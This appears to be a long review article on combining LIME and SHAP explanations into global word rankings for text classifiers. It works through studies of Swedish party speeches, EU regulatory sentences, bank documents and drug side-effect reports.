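"The" comes first by number of top-ten places and by sum, although each of its scores is tiny. Division reverses the order. "The" occurs in every speech but seldom reaches the top ten, so a small sum is spread over a large denominator. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, use this kind of normalised score:

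hⱼ = (1/mⱼ) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ

Wᵢⱼ is the score of word j in text i, and mⱼ is the number of times the word occurs in the explained texts. If mⱼ counts every occurrence, as this definition suggests, repeating a word within a text lowers its normalised score further, because LIME gives a word one score per text however often it appears. If each of the 40 speeches contains "unemployed" twice, the word's normalised score falls from 0.075 to 0.0375.

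Ranking words by their average score has its own bias, toward rare words. If single LIME scores vary randomly by about 0.05, an average over 40 speeches has an error of about 0.008, and an average over three has an error of about 0.03. A vocabulary contains thousands of rare words, so some of them rank at the top by chance. Analysts usually set a minimum count to reduce this effect. Saynova and colleagues drop words found in two or fewer speeches.

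Lists from real classifiers show both biases. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) explained classifiers that detect spam among Amazon reviews. It used anchors, words that keep the prediction the same with high probability when other words change. For genuine toy reviews, ranking words by how often they were anchors gave a list that began "not, but, it, the, disappointment". Dividing that count by each word's total occurrences gave "narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains".

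Their own method compares a word's share of anchor occurrences with its share of other occurrences. With the setting they use, the score before smoothing is twice the anchor share minus the other share. Suppose "the" makes up 3% of anchor occurrences and 5% of the rest, while "broke" makes up 1.5% and 0.1%. "The" scores 1% and "broke" scores 2.9%. A word whose only occurrence is one of 10,000 anchor occurrences scores only 0.02%. For the toy reviews, this method put "broke", "small" and "waste" in the top ten, though "not" and "but" still ranked highest.

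Researchers disagree about which rule describes a model best, in large part because they test the rules differently. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, combined LIME scores for a sentiment classifier and for a classifier of newsgroup posts with 20 classes. They removed words from each text in the order of the global ranking and recorded the fall in the predicted probability. Ranking by the square root of the summed scores, which gives the same order as the sum, did only slightly better than removing words at random. Ranking by the average did clearly better. Mor and colleagues found the average worst, but they removed only the 20 highest-ranked words overall, so texts that contained none of them did not change. A rare word therefore has little effect on their results, however strongly the classifier responds to it.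 In van der Linden and colleagues' test, every text loses its own highest-ranked words, including rare ones. The average thus seems better at ordering the words within a text, and the sum better at finding a few words that affect many texts.

All these rules also assume that a score of 0.10 means the same in every text. Van der Linden and colleagues doubt this, because a score's size depends on the number of words in the explanation and the predicted probability. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021) deals with part of the problem by scaling each document's scores to a standard overall size before averaging them.

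The same paper examines another source of chance, the training run. The researchers trained a classifier to sort web pages into eight genres, repeating the training 100 times on different random splits of 38,760 texts. They kept only the words that ranked high in a large enough share of the runs. For how-to pages, "how", "recipe" and "tips" qualified in every run and "scenario" in 67%. The genre of spoken texts, which the classifier recognised poorly, had no stable words. Stable words are not always good evidence, however. The news agency names "afp" and "reuters" qualified in every run as signs of narrative, presumably because the collection contains many agency reports.

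### SP-LIME picks texts instead of words

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a few well-chosen explanations. Their method, SP-LIME, arranges the explanations in a matrix with one row per text and one column per word. Each word gets an importance equal to the square root of its summed absolute scores:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME builds a set by repeatedly adding the text that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number of texts a person is willing to read. Finding the best possible set would take too long, but this procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

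In the table above, the importances are 2.45 for "the", 1.73 for "unemployed" and 0.60 for "privatisation". A speech explained by "the" and "unemployed" covers a total importance of 4.18, and one explained by "unemployed" and "privatisation" covers 2.33. SP-LIME picks the first speech. The second would then add only 0.60, because "unemployed" is already covered. The square root makes a very frequent word count for less against several moderately frequent ones, but it keeps single words in the same order, and texts with common words in their explanations still tend to come first.

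The method did help people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from the original newsgroup classifier and the one trained on cleaned posts. Workers who saw six texts picked by SP-LIME chose the better classifier more often than workers who saw six random ones. In another experiment, workers marked words for deletion over three rounds, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each. Workers removed 200 words on average with SP-LIME's texts, compared with 157 with random texts, and the resulting classifiers did better on outside web pages. A preference for frequent words helps here because an artefact such as "Posting" affects many texts, but it is less useful to someone who wants to see a field's specialist vocabulary.

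### Two parties in the Swedish parliament

Saynova and colleagues wanted to separate that vocabulary from the small differences in common words that a classifier can also use. They took debates in the Swedish parliament from 1993 to 2018 and set the task of telling whether a speaker belonged to the Social Democrats or the Moderates, the main parties of the left and right. They removed the names of people and parties that an automatic search could find, dropped speeches of fewer than 50 words, and balanced the two classes. This left 108,169 speeches for training, 12,019 for testing and 2,000 for the explanations.

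A Swedish version of BERT, a widely used transformer, reached 78.4% accuracy on the test speeches after fine-tuning. A linear classifier that used single words reached 76.9%, and adding two- and three-word phrases did not improve it. Individual words therefore carried most of the signal the researchers could capture. The linear classifier's weights gave a first hint of which kinds of words mattered, since the most predictive ones included both "unemployed" and "also".

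Two human annotators labelled 100 of the speeches and got 58% and 56% right. The margin of error for 100 speeches is about ten points either way, so neither did clearly better than guessing, though both did clearly worse than BERT. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each assigned about half the speeches to each party, they gave the same answer on about 70, with both right on 42 and both wrong on 28. Two annotators with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would agree on about 51. The annotators apparently shared ideas about how the parties talk, and those ideas often misled them.

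The researchers ran LIME on the 2,000 speeches and kept the ten highest-scoring words in each. They put words that pushed a prediction towards the Moderates in one set and words that pushed it towards the Social Democrats in another. After they dropped words found in two or fewer speeches, the sets held 1,456 and 1,334 words. They then sorted each set by the normalised score and, separately, by a measure taken from word embeddings.

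Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings during training, so they lie close together as points in space. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which these points spread out most, and a word's position along that direction is its first principal component. If each embedding had only two numbers, "tax cuts" might be at (4, 1), "budget bill" at (5, 2), "together" at (−4, −1) and "beautiful" at (−5, −2). These points spread out most along the direction (0.95, 0.32). Multiplying each word's first number by 0.95 and its second by 0.32, then adding the results, gives positions of about 4.1 for "tax cuts", 5.4 for "budget bill", −4.1 for "together" and −5.4 for "beautiful".

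Saynova and colleagues expected the direction of greatest spread to separate political from general words, because embeddings trained on general Swedish text should place the terms of parliamentary debate close together and apart from other words. The method does not guarantee this separation, but the rankings are largely consistent with it. Most of the entries below are single Swedish words.

| Set and ranking | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
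|---|---|---|
| Moderates, normalised score | left-wing government, poverty alleviation, benefits dependency | as, one (two forms) |
| Moderates, PCA | expenditure area, the budget bill, employment tax credit | high quality, beautiful, classic |
| Social Democrats, normalised score | the deliberation, moderate-led, kd | have, of, for |
| Social Democrats, PCA | the budget bill, labour market policy, a word for the Moderates | together, u, lady |

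The normalised score ranks stop words lowest, while PCA ranks general terms lowest, including "high quality", which could well belong to a policy argument. Some of the top-ranked terms are not about policy. "The deliberation" refers to parliamentary procedure, and "moderate-led" and "kd", an abbreviation for the Christian Democrats, are party references that remained after the clean-up.

SP-LIME made the same classifier appear to rely much less on political words. The explanation of its top-ranked speech consisted mostly of common words such as "is", "the", "as" and "we", and the only political terms were "NATO membership" and "the coalition government". Speeches with several policy words, such as "deregulations" and "tax cuts", appeared further down its list of 20.

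### Why "the budget bill" marks both parties

"The budget bill" is near the top of the PCA ranking for both parties. Saynova and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of single words, and think the parties probably mention the bill in different contexts. For example, a government speaker may defend "our budget bill" while an opponent attacks "the government's budget bill", but a score for one word cannot show this difference.

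The PCA ranking also makes such overlaps likely. A word's embedding is the same whichever party uses it, so its position reflects how specialised the word is, not how strongly it is associated with a party. Any political term that LIME places in both sets will therefore tend to rank high in both. The normalised score does use the strength of the evidence, but it depends on how the analyst treats signs. Suppose a word occurs in 40 speeches, scoring 0.10 towards the Moderates in 20 of them and 0.10 towards the Social Democrats in the other 20. Adding the signed scores gives zero, and averaging the absolute scores gives 0.10. Sorting the scores by party before dividing by 40 gives 0.05 for each.

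Van der Linden and colleagues' rule gives a lower rank to words that are important to several classes. It multiplies the square root of a word's summed scores by a weight that is close to 1 if the word's importance all belongs to one class and close to 0 if it is spread evenly. The rule did better than the plain average on their 20-class task. For the Swedish debates, it would remove "the budget bill" from both lists, which would also remove any sign that the parties talk about the budget differently.

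To recover the difference, Saynova and colleagues add a keyword-in-context search, which prints every occurrence of each top word with the words around it, 20 on either side in their examples. In the examples for "labour market policy", which come from the Social Democrats, one speaker wants a new policy and more spending on training, and another argues that some people will need special support to find work. The researchers take this as a sign that the word is valid evidence, because calls for more labour market measures fit the party's politics.

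This kind of search works for words that occur a few dozen times. For "the" it would print thousands of lines, which is another reason to separate specialist terms from stop words. The search can quickly expose a misreading, for example if "of peace" turned out to come from the title of one committee report. But the lines show what the speaker meant by a word, and the classifier may have relied on something else in the speech. Comparing lines from both parties would be more informative than reading only one party's, since a Moderate might also call for a good labour market policy.

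### Are predictions based on political words more accurate?

Saynova and colleagues also examined whether the classifier's accuracy varied with the kind of words in the explanations. For each of the 2,000 speeches, they added up the PCA positions of the ten explanation words. A positive sum means that political vocabulary predominated. The classifier correctly labelled 186 of the 211 speeches with a positive sum (88.15%) and 1,413 of the other 1,789 (78.98%).

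The gap is 9.2 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.8815 × 0.1185/211 + 0.7898 × 0.2102/1,789) ≈ 0.024

so a 95% interval runs from about 4.4 to 13.9 points. If the two groups really had the same accuracy, a gap this large would turn up about once in 600 samples. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It comes down to 19 speeches, because at the accuracy of the larger group the classifier would have made about 44 errors on the 211 speeches, and it made 25. The calculation also treats the speeches as independent. Several may come from one debate or one speaker, which would make the true interval wider.

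The subject of the debate could by itself produce this gap, so the gap does not show that political words cause correct predictions. Suppose the classifier gets 90% of budget speeches right and 78% of all others, for reasons unrelated to the words in the explanation. If budget speeches make up 85% of the smaller group and 10% of the larger, the accuracies would be 88.2% and 79.2% respectively, almost exactly what the researchers found.

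The influence may also run the other way. LIME always lists ten words, whatever their scores, so when no word changes the prediction much, the list can include common words with small scores. A list of stop words would then result from a speech that offers little evidence. Party references left in the data may also play a part, since "moderate-led" counts as political vocabulary and comes close to naming the speaker's opponents.

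Saynova and colleagues claim only a correlation, and suggest that policy terms may be more robust than habits of speech, which a few frequent speakers can dominate. That is plausible, but general words, rather than policy terms, dominated the explanation for 88% of the classifier's 1,599 correct predictions.

### Lists built from correct predictions

The algorithm in *Class Explanations* builds the class rankings only from correctly classified speeches. This makes sense for describing what the classifier has learned about each party, and the paper notes that the same steps could be run on the misclassified speeches. But a ranking that leaves out the errors cannot show that a word that helps the classifier in some speeches misleads it in others.

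In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) computed SHAP scores for two transformers that label news sentences as biased or neutral, and examined correct and incorrect predictions separately. For one model, "illegal" had an average score of 0.35 in sentences the model correctly flagged as biased and 0.14 in neutral sentences it wrongly flagged. A list drawn only from correct predictions would present "illegal" as a strong sign of bias without showing that it also contributed to false alarms. Across all words, this model's scores were larger in false alarms than in correct detections, so large scores did not mean that a prediction was correct.

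The second model showed the opposite pattern. It wrongly flagged 5.7% of neutral sentences, compared with 15.6% for the first, but found only 70% of the biased ones, compared with 80%. The comparison rests on only 37 false alarms from the first model and 12 from the second. Ghosh's overall rankings also show the bias of averages toward rare words. The highest-scoring words for the second model included "heartlessness" and "flippantly", which are unlikely to have occurred more than once or twice in the 212 sentences he explained.

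Averaging over more explanations reduces random errors in the scores but not systematic ones. If a method scores commas 0.02 too high in every text, the average over 2,000 texts is still 0.02 too high. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for such errors with artificial sequences of full stops and commas. Scores from integrated gradients varied little with position in the sequence but were higher for full stops than for commas. The paper reports similar systematic biases across six scoring methods and two classifiers. A stop word near the top of a class ranking may therefore reflect the scoring method rather than the classifier.

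### Weighting and grouping the explanations

LIME's scores mean little where its linear model fits the classifier poorly, so some explanations deserve less weight than others. In a Lithuanian master's thesis on combining LIME explanations, *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas*, Zokaitytė (2025) weights each explanation by R², the share of the variation in the classifier's output that the linear model reproduces. The weighting made the combined rankings more stable and closer to the true importance of the features. The experiments used tabular data, not text. LIME may fit less well on text, where a single document can contain hundreds of features.

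A single list can also average scores across situations in which the classifier behaves differently. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, therefore group their texts before combining the scores. Their classifier detects language models posing as customers in hotel and travel chats. They divide each message by dialogue act, or what a passage does in the conversation, such as stating a preferred area or the number of travellers. They then list the words for each class separately for each act. When customers stated their travel needs, phrases such as "any options?" pointed to a machine, and personal details such as "my wife" pointed to a human.

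One of their ranking formulas also keeps rare words from ranking too high. It puts words that scored towards "machine" in one collection and words that scored towards "human" in another, then compares how common each word is in the two after adding some imaginary occurrences to both counts. Suppose the collections are the same size and the formula adds ten occurrences to each count. A word found three times in one collection and never in the other has a ratio of 13 to 10, or 1.3, instead of infinity. A word found 300 times in one and 100 times in the other has a ratio of 310 to 110, or 2.8, so it ranks higher.

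Yuan and colleagues tested the lists by removing the top words from each message. The classifier's confidence fell more with the lists grouped by dialogue act than with a single list, for both datasets, both classes and both ranking formulas. This is probably in part because a list made from similar passages contains more words that occur in the message, and only those words can be removed. This overlap is also useful in itself to a reader who wants to understand one message. The same approach could suit legal texts, where "shall" serves a different purpose in a definition, a duty and an amendment.

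## Legal and compliance texts: which words mark a sentence as regulatory

Legal drafters use "shall" to impose duties. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds that this is the word's main use in that law, but notes that in legal acts it can also bring about a legal fact. For example, "This Decision shall enter into force on the date of its adoption" imposes no duty. A program that counted every "shall" would therefore overstate how much a law regulates.

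In *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how densely EU law regulates and how that has changed over time. They trained a classifier to pick out sentences that impose duties, then used LIME to find the words that influenced its decisions.

### Actor, duty word and aim

Brandsma and colleagues take their definition of a regulatory sentence from the Institutional Grammar Tool, a scheme by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. It divides a rule into the actor it applies to, the duty word ("must" or "shall"), the aim (the required action or outcome), the conditions, and the penalty for breaking it. They call a sentence regulatory if it contains at least the actor, the duty word and the aim. The actor must be a noun for someone or something that acts, such as "citizens" in "Citizens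 must separate their recyclables". They don't count a later sentence that only says when citizens must do this, because that would make one rule look like two.

The definition also excludes some sentences that plainly restrict what people may do. *Interpreting the sentence classification of legal texts using LIME*, a tutorial from DIANNA, the software library the researchers used, includes a sentence that bans buying or importing crude oil from Syria. The sentence uses the words "shall be prohibited" but doesn't name anyone, so its correct label is non-regulatory.

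To build the dataset, Brandsma and colleagues kept only the articles of each act and discarded every sentence without "shall" or "must", which left about 600,000 sentences. They drew seven at random from each combination of year and policy area from 1971 to 2022, about 7,200 in total. Two specialists in EU public policy each labelled half. Because they labelled different sentences, their rate of agreement is unknown, and some of the classifier's apparent errors may reflect debatable labels. The researchers also report that they sampled mainly from 2000 onwards because older documents contained scanning errors, which seems inconsistent with sampling equally by year.

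### A classifier and a set of grammar rules

The classifier uses LEGAL-BERT, a transformer trained on legal documents, to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers left LEGAL-BERT unchanged and trained only XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to classify those lists. Legal training data helped only slightly, with accuracy at 0.84 using LEGAL-BERT and 0.82 using ordinary BERT.

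The rival method uses grammar to apply the definition. A parser, which works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, looks for a verb attached to "shall" or "must". It then looks for a path from that verb to a noun for an actor. The list of these nouns comes from ConceptNet, a public database of words and their relations. The researchers developed the rules on 100 sentences, and the finished method classified 88 of those same sentences correctly.

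Both methods then classified the same test set, a fifth of the labelled sentences. Precision is the share of sentences classified as regulatory that actually were, and recall is the share of regulatory sentences that were classified as regulatory.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision, regulatory | Recall, regulatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGAL-BERT features with XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Grammar rules | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

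The two methods agreed with each other less than their accuracies might suggest. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.58. It is calculated as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The precision and recall figures imply that the methods labelled about 40% of sentences regulatory. Chance disagreement is then 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and an alpha of 0.58 means that the methods disagreed on about 20% of sentences. Since every sentence has only two possible labels, one method was right in each of these cases. The accuracies imply that only the classifier was right on about 12% of the test set and only the grammar rules on about 8%, while both were wrong on another 8%.

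Brandsma and colleagues concluded that the classifier had not simply learned the grammar rules, which prompted the explanation study. This conclusion is sound for the rules as programmed, but those rules had an alpha of only 0.59 with the experts' labels. A classifier that applied the definition perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the rules about as often. The classifier's low agreement with the rules does not show whether it had learned the definition or something correlated with it.

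### Fifteen verbs and "following"

The researchers ran LIME on 300 randomly chosen test sentences and kept only those the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier's overall accuracy suggests that this would leave about 250 sentences, of which somewhat over 100 would be regulatory. For each sentence, they took the three words with the highest scores. They counted how often each word reached the top three in each class and dropped words that did so fewer than five times.

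Fifteen of the 25 words on the regulatory list were verbs for the action a rule requires, while the non-regulatory list contained no verbs. Brandsma and colleagues describe the non-regulatory words as typical of conditions and background details. The second most frequent word on that list was "following", which they connect with amendments, since these often state that an article "is replaced by the following". The phrase "replaced by the following" occurs in 275 of the 7,200 labelled sentences and in about 14,000 sentences of the full collection.

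"Following" can be good evidence that a sentence is non-regulatory under the researchers' rules. They treat amendments as non-regulatory because an amendment adjusts an existing rule. An amendment sentence enters the dataset only if it contains "shall" or "must", which may be in the new text that the amendment inserts. Such a sentence can contain an actor, a duty word and an aim and still be non-regulatory, so "following" gives the classifier information that those three parts do not. Someone who wanted to know what a company must do after an amendment would need different labels. "Following" also introduces lists and conditions, and single-word scores dilute the effect of a phrase, so the list of scored words cannot show how much of the score for "following" comes from amendments.

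The verbs are notable because verbs make up only a small part of most legal sentences. But counting how often a word ranks in the top three favours common verbs, and a word needed to rank there in only five sentences to make the list. The published counts do not show how often the same verbs appeared without ranking that high. Like the Swedish party rankings, they also leave out false alarms.

The DIANNA tutorial gives every score, not just the top three, for one sentence, which begins "The relevant Member State shall inform the other Member States" and concerns authorisations granted under an article. The classifier is closely related to the main one and is built on a network further trained on Indian legal documents. "Shall" scored 0.17, "inform" 0.14 and "States" 0.13. The words "of" and "under" and the full stop each scored about 0.12, and the other twelve scores were between 0.04 and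 0.09. The scores add up to 1.6, but a probability cannot change by more than 1, so LIME must have counted some joint effects more than once.

The three highest-scoring words in this sentence are a duty word, an action and part of an actor, which matches the definition almost perfectly, but "of" and the full stop also score highly. The tutorial suggests that "of" does so because the network has learned phrases such as "United States of America", but this is a guess, and it would not explain the full stop. In three repeat runs, "States" scored between 0.124 and 0.168 and "of" between 0.103 and 0.125, so which of them ranks third can depend on chance.

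### What the filter for "shall" and "must" rules out

"Shall" has the highest score in the tutorial's sentence, even though every sentence in the training data contained "shall" or "must", so the presence of a duty word could not help the classifier separate the classes. LIME can still give "shall" a high score because it compares the sentence with copies without that word. The training data had no sentences without a duty word, so the classifier's output for those copies is an extrapolation. The score shows that removing "shall" changes the output for this sentence, but not that "shall" distinguishes regulatory sentences from others.

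Differences in how duty words are used could still have helped the classifier. "Must" may be more common in one class, or "shall" may appear in a different place in regulatory sentences. The study did not separate these possibilities from the mere presence of the words.

The filter also makes the verbs on the list more credible as part of what the classifier learned. A classifier that called every sentence containing "shall" or "must" regulatory would have been right on less than half of the test set, so an accuracy of 0.84 must come from other parts of the sentence.

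Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, measured the effect of the duty word itself in everyday moral situations. They gave language models 445 items from each of several datasets, with and without "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to", and asked whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expresses a duty. One dataset described ordinary situations that involve no obligation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, labelled 2% of these deontic without a duty word and 98% with one. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 0% to 54%. Negation made little difference to GPT-4o, which also labelled 98% of the sentences deontic when they contained a phrase such as "must not".

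Part of this effect is reasonable, since adding "must" changes what a sentence expresses. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), human ratings of the ordinary situations also rose when the duty word was added, but only from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. The items were not legal texts and the models are now old, so the figures do not carry over to EU law. But they show how much a duty word can influence a classifier, which cannot be measured on a dataset where every sentence has one.

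### Does the classifier know who can bear a duty?

The EU classifier wrongly labelled a sentence that begins "The data exchange shall comply with" as regulatory. The sentence does not meet the definition because a data exchange is a process and cannot bear a legal duty. Brandsma and colleagues found more than ten errors of this type, about 1% of the test set. The grammar rules correctly classified these sentences as non-regulatory because the nouns did not denote actors.

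Brandsma and colleagues also give examples of sentences that the classifier labelled correctly but the grammar rules missed, because neither the parser nor ConceptNet recognised the actors. In some, such as those beginning "It shall inform the Council" and "They shall keep", a pronoun stands for the actor. In others, the actor is an abbreviation, such as "ISSB" for the International Sustainability Standards Board. The researchers take these examples as a sign that the classifier handles implied and unfamiliar actors better than the rules do.

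A simpler explanation for both the successes and the errors is that the classifier relied little on the subject and mostly on verbs such as "inform", "keep" and "comply". Such a classifier would get the pronouns and abbreviations right and the data exchange wrong. The verbs on the LIME list fit this explanation, as does the tutorial's sentence, in which "inform" scored about twice as much as either occurrence of "Member". Changing only the subject would help to decide between the two accounts. If "operators shall comply" and "the data exchange shall comply" received almost the same probability, the classifier would not be using the actor.

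An accuracy of 0.84 on the 1,451 test sentences means about 230 errors, and well over 200 of them have some other cause. *Reproducibility data for a study of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, the project's public data record, contains the test sentences with the experts' labels and the output of both methods. Other researchers could use it to look for patterns in the remaining errors.

### Length and position

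Brandsma and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to associate longer sentences with the non-regulatory class, a cue that a list of words cannot show. Among the correctly classified sentences in the LIME sample, non-regulatory ones had a mean length of 441 characters, compared with 217 for regulatory ones. The medians were closer, at 246 and 166, so a few very long sentences account for much of the gap in means.

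The researchers found no significant difference in mean or median sentence length between the classes in the training data, which makes the gap in the sample harder to interpret. The classifier may use length, in which case it would tend to misclassify long regulatory sentences and short non-regulatory ones. The researchers removed all errors before measuring, which could then have produced the gap. Alternatively, very long sentences may be easy to recognise because they contain more of the vocabulary of conditions and amendments. Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect predictions within each class would be a first step towards distinguishing these explanations.

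LIME would not give sentence length a high score of its own. Every deletion shortens the sentence, so the effect of length would be spread across all the words. The tutorial's code also limits how length could matter, because it passes only the first 512 characters of a sentence to the network. In that version of the classifier, a sentence of 600 characters and one of 2,000 both produce an input of 512 characters.

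The study's figures on word position need similar caution. Brandsma and colleagues report that the most influential words lie on average 8.1% of the way into a sentence, in both classes. In the tutorial's sentence, however, "shall" starts 23% of the way in and "inform" 29%. A mix-up of units may explain the low average, because the software counts position in words, while the researchers divided position by the sentence's length in characters. An English word and the space after it take up about six characters, so if they used the software's word numbers, influential words spread evenly over a sentence would average about 8% instead of 50%. The most influential words may therefore be anywhere in the sentence.

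### Financial reports: a keyword filter on one class

In the EU study, both classes passed through the same keyword filter. Filtering only one class has the opposite effect, because the keywords then distinguish the classes. In *FinAI-BERT*, Zafar (2025) fine-tuned BERT to find sentences about artificial intelligence in the annual reports of US banks. The dataset has 1,586 sentences from 669 reports, and half of the sentences are about AI. Zafar collected that half by searching for terms such as "machine learning" and "deep learning" and removing irrelevant matches by hand. The other half came from sentences that contained none of the search terms.

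The classifier reached 99.37% accuracy on held-out sentences. SHAP gave high scores to "machine learning", "AI-powered" and "chatbot", and Zafar concludes that the classifier relies on meaningful words rather than superficial patterns. But the search terms had already made such words the main difference between the classes, so a classifier that only matched keywords would produce the same explanations and probably almost the same accuracy. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, reached 99% using only weighted word counts.

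The words are valid evidence, since a sentence about machine learning is usually about AI. It remains unknown whether the classifier has learned more than the search terms. If it has, it should recognise an AI system described without them and reject a sentence that uses one only in passing. Zafar removed the irrelevant matches, which would have been useful examples of such passing uses. He reports perfect accuracy on hand-written edge cases but does not say how many there were. The paper's main results also conflict, since an accuracy of 99.37% corresponds to two errors in the stated test set of 318 sentences, but the paper elsewhere reports no errors on 390.

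Zafar checked whether the classifier relied on sentence length and found a correlation of 0.185 between length and the predicted probability of the AI class. Length would account for about 3% of the variation in that probability, so it is unlikely to be the main basis for the predictions.

### Bank documents written from templates

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Explainable AI for Automatic Document Classification in Regulated Finance*, Stenhammar and Alavala (2026) went further and generated all of their texts, because the bank they worked with had real documents that were too sensitive to use. They fine-tuned BERT to sort documents into four levels (public, internal, confidential and strictly confidential). A program wrote each document by choosing a template for the intended level and filling in random departments, dates, figures and phrases.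 The classifier correctly labelled all 320 validation documents, 80 from each level.

Integrated gradients gave high scores to "salary" and "compensation" in a confidential document and to "insider", "disclosure" and "regulations" in a strictly confidential one. The templates determined which words went with which level, so the explanations largely recovered what the researchers had put in, though a compliance officer would probably find the lists convincing. The explanations do not show that the same words separate the levels in a real bank, where a public annual report may discuss both compensation and disclosure.

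Some of the top words appear to come from the templates. The five highest-scoring words for a public document included "com", which evidently came from the invented bank's web address. "Strictly" was among the words most characteristic of strictly confidential documents, and "confidential" also scored high in that class. If a document's text includes its confidentiality level, a classifier can predict the label from those words, much as a statute classifier can when a case description names the section.

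The thesis also extracted attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others in a transformer. It compared the top tokens by attention with those by integrated gradients using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The average was 0.108, about the same as for two five-word lists that share one word (1/9, or 0.11). The two methods therefore mostly ranked different words highest for the same correct predictions.

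The bank then supplied six more synthetic documents that did not follow the templates. The classifier got three wrong, each time choosing too high a level. Training may have encouraged this, because Stenhammar and Alavala penalised errors on sensitive documents more heavily. Two of the six documents were about 50 pages long, far more than BERT can process at once, so the classifier received only a small part of each. Six documents are too few to estimate accuracy, but three errors after a perfect validation score support the researchers' suspicion that the classifier had partly learned the templates.

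### When specialist terms count for too little

An explanation can also show that a classifier gives little weight to the field's vocabulary. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, examined a general model that can classify texts without training examples. They gave it one sentence about a hedge fund that uses artificial intelligence to trade, and six sectors to choose from. The model assigned technology a probability of 64% and finance only 14%.

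Chen and Guo calculated Shapley values for whole phrases, which Brandsma and colleagues had wanted but believed existing methods could not provide. Chen and Guo chose the phrases by hand and compared the sentence with a neutral one about a firm that "applies service to its operations".

| Phrase | Effect on technology | Effect on finance |
|---|---|---|
| quantitative investment management | −0.09 | +0.11 |
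| artificial intelligence and machine learning | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| trading strategies | +0.02 | +0.06 |

The AI phrase outweighed both financial phrases combined. Chen and Guo infer that the model is fairly insensitive to some financial terms and may need training on financial text. It responds strongly to others, such as "lending", which added 0.48 to the probability of finance in their description of an online lender. The researchers chose these individual examples as illustrations, so they do not show how common the problem is. ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model, gave a more reasonable answer for the hedge fund.

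## Reports of drug side effects and the official criteria for seriousness

Clinical trials are often too small to reveal a medicine's rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports of suspected reactions after the medicine goes on sale. Health professionals and patients in Sweden send these reports to the Swedish Medical Products Agency, which assesses the serious ones first. Reporters tick boxes to show which official criteria for seriousness apply. If they overlook one, a serious report is queued with the minor ones.

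Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023), in *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, trained classifiers to find such reports using only the list of reactions, such as "headache" or "rash", and the free-text description. They also gave 200 reports to two experienced assessors, who worked from the same text and matched the agency's recorded labels in 80% and 78% of cases. Either the text often leaves room for disagreement or some of the recorded labels are wrong.

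In the follow-up study *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) explained the predictions of four classifiers and compared the highest-scoring words with the official criteria. They then looked for patterns in the errors.

### What counts as serious

Under the five criteria that Dürlich and colleagues use, a reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens the patient's life, leads to a hospital stay or prolongs one, causes lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard that took effect in the EU in March 2026, has a sixth criterion for other important medical events. These may endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of the other outcomes. Examples include convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay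 and allergic narrowing of the airways that needs intensive emergency-room treatment.

Matching words is only a rough way to apply these criteria. Under the guideline, a reaction is life-threatening only if the patient was at risk of death when it happened. A reaction that might have killed the patient if it had been more severe does not qualify, though its report may well contain the word "fatal".

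### Four classifiers and what they miss

Dürlich and colleagues fine-tuned four Swedish language models on 11,988 reports from 2017 to 2020, 37% of them labelled "serious". KB-BERT was trained on general Swedish text. SweDeClin-BERT is KB-BERT with further training on clinical text, and AER-BERT is a larger BERT model with further training on the agency's old reports. GPT-SW3 is a text-generating model, which they used in a small version with 1.3 billion parameters.

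They tested the classifiers on 3,443 reports from 2021. In the table, specificity is the share of non-serious reports that a classifier labelled as non-serious, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BERT | 0.819 | 0.833 | 0.583 | 0.940 | 0.686 |
| SweDeClin-BERT | 0.813 | 0.891 | 0.512 | 0.967 | 0.650 |
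| AER-BERT | 0.830 | 0.845 | 0.612 | 0.943 | 0.710 |
| GPT-SW3 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.653 | 0.909 | 0.714 |

The two models are almost equally accurate, and labelling every report non-serious would have given an accuracy of 66%. Their errors differ more. SweDeClin-BERT missed about 570 of the 1,170 serious reports and wrongly flagged about 75 non-serious ones, while GPT-SW3 missed about 405 and wrongly flagged about 205. GPT-SW3's balance probably suits the agency better, because a wrongly flagged report takes an assessor some time to read, while a missed one stays in the queue.

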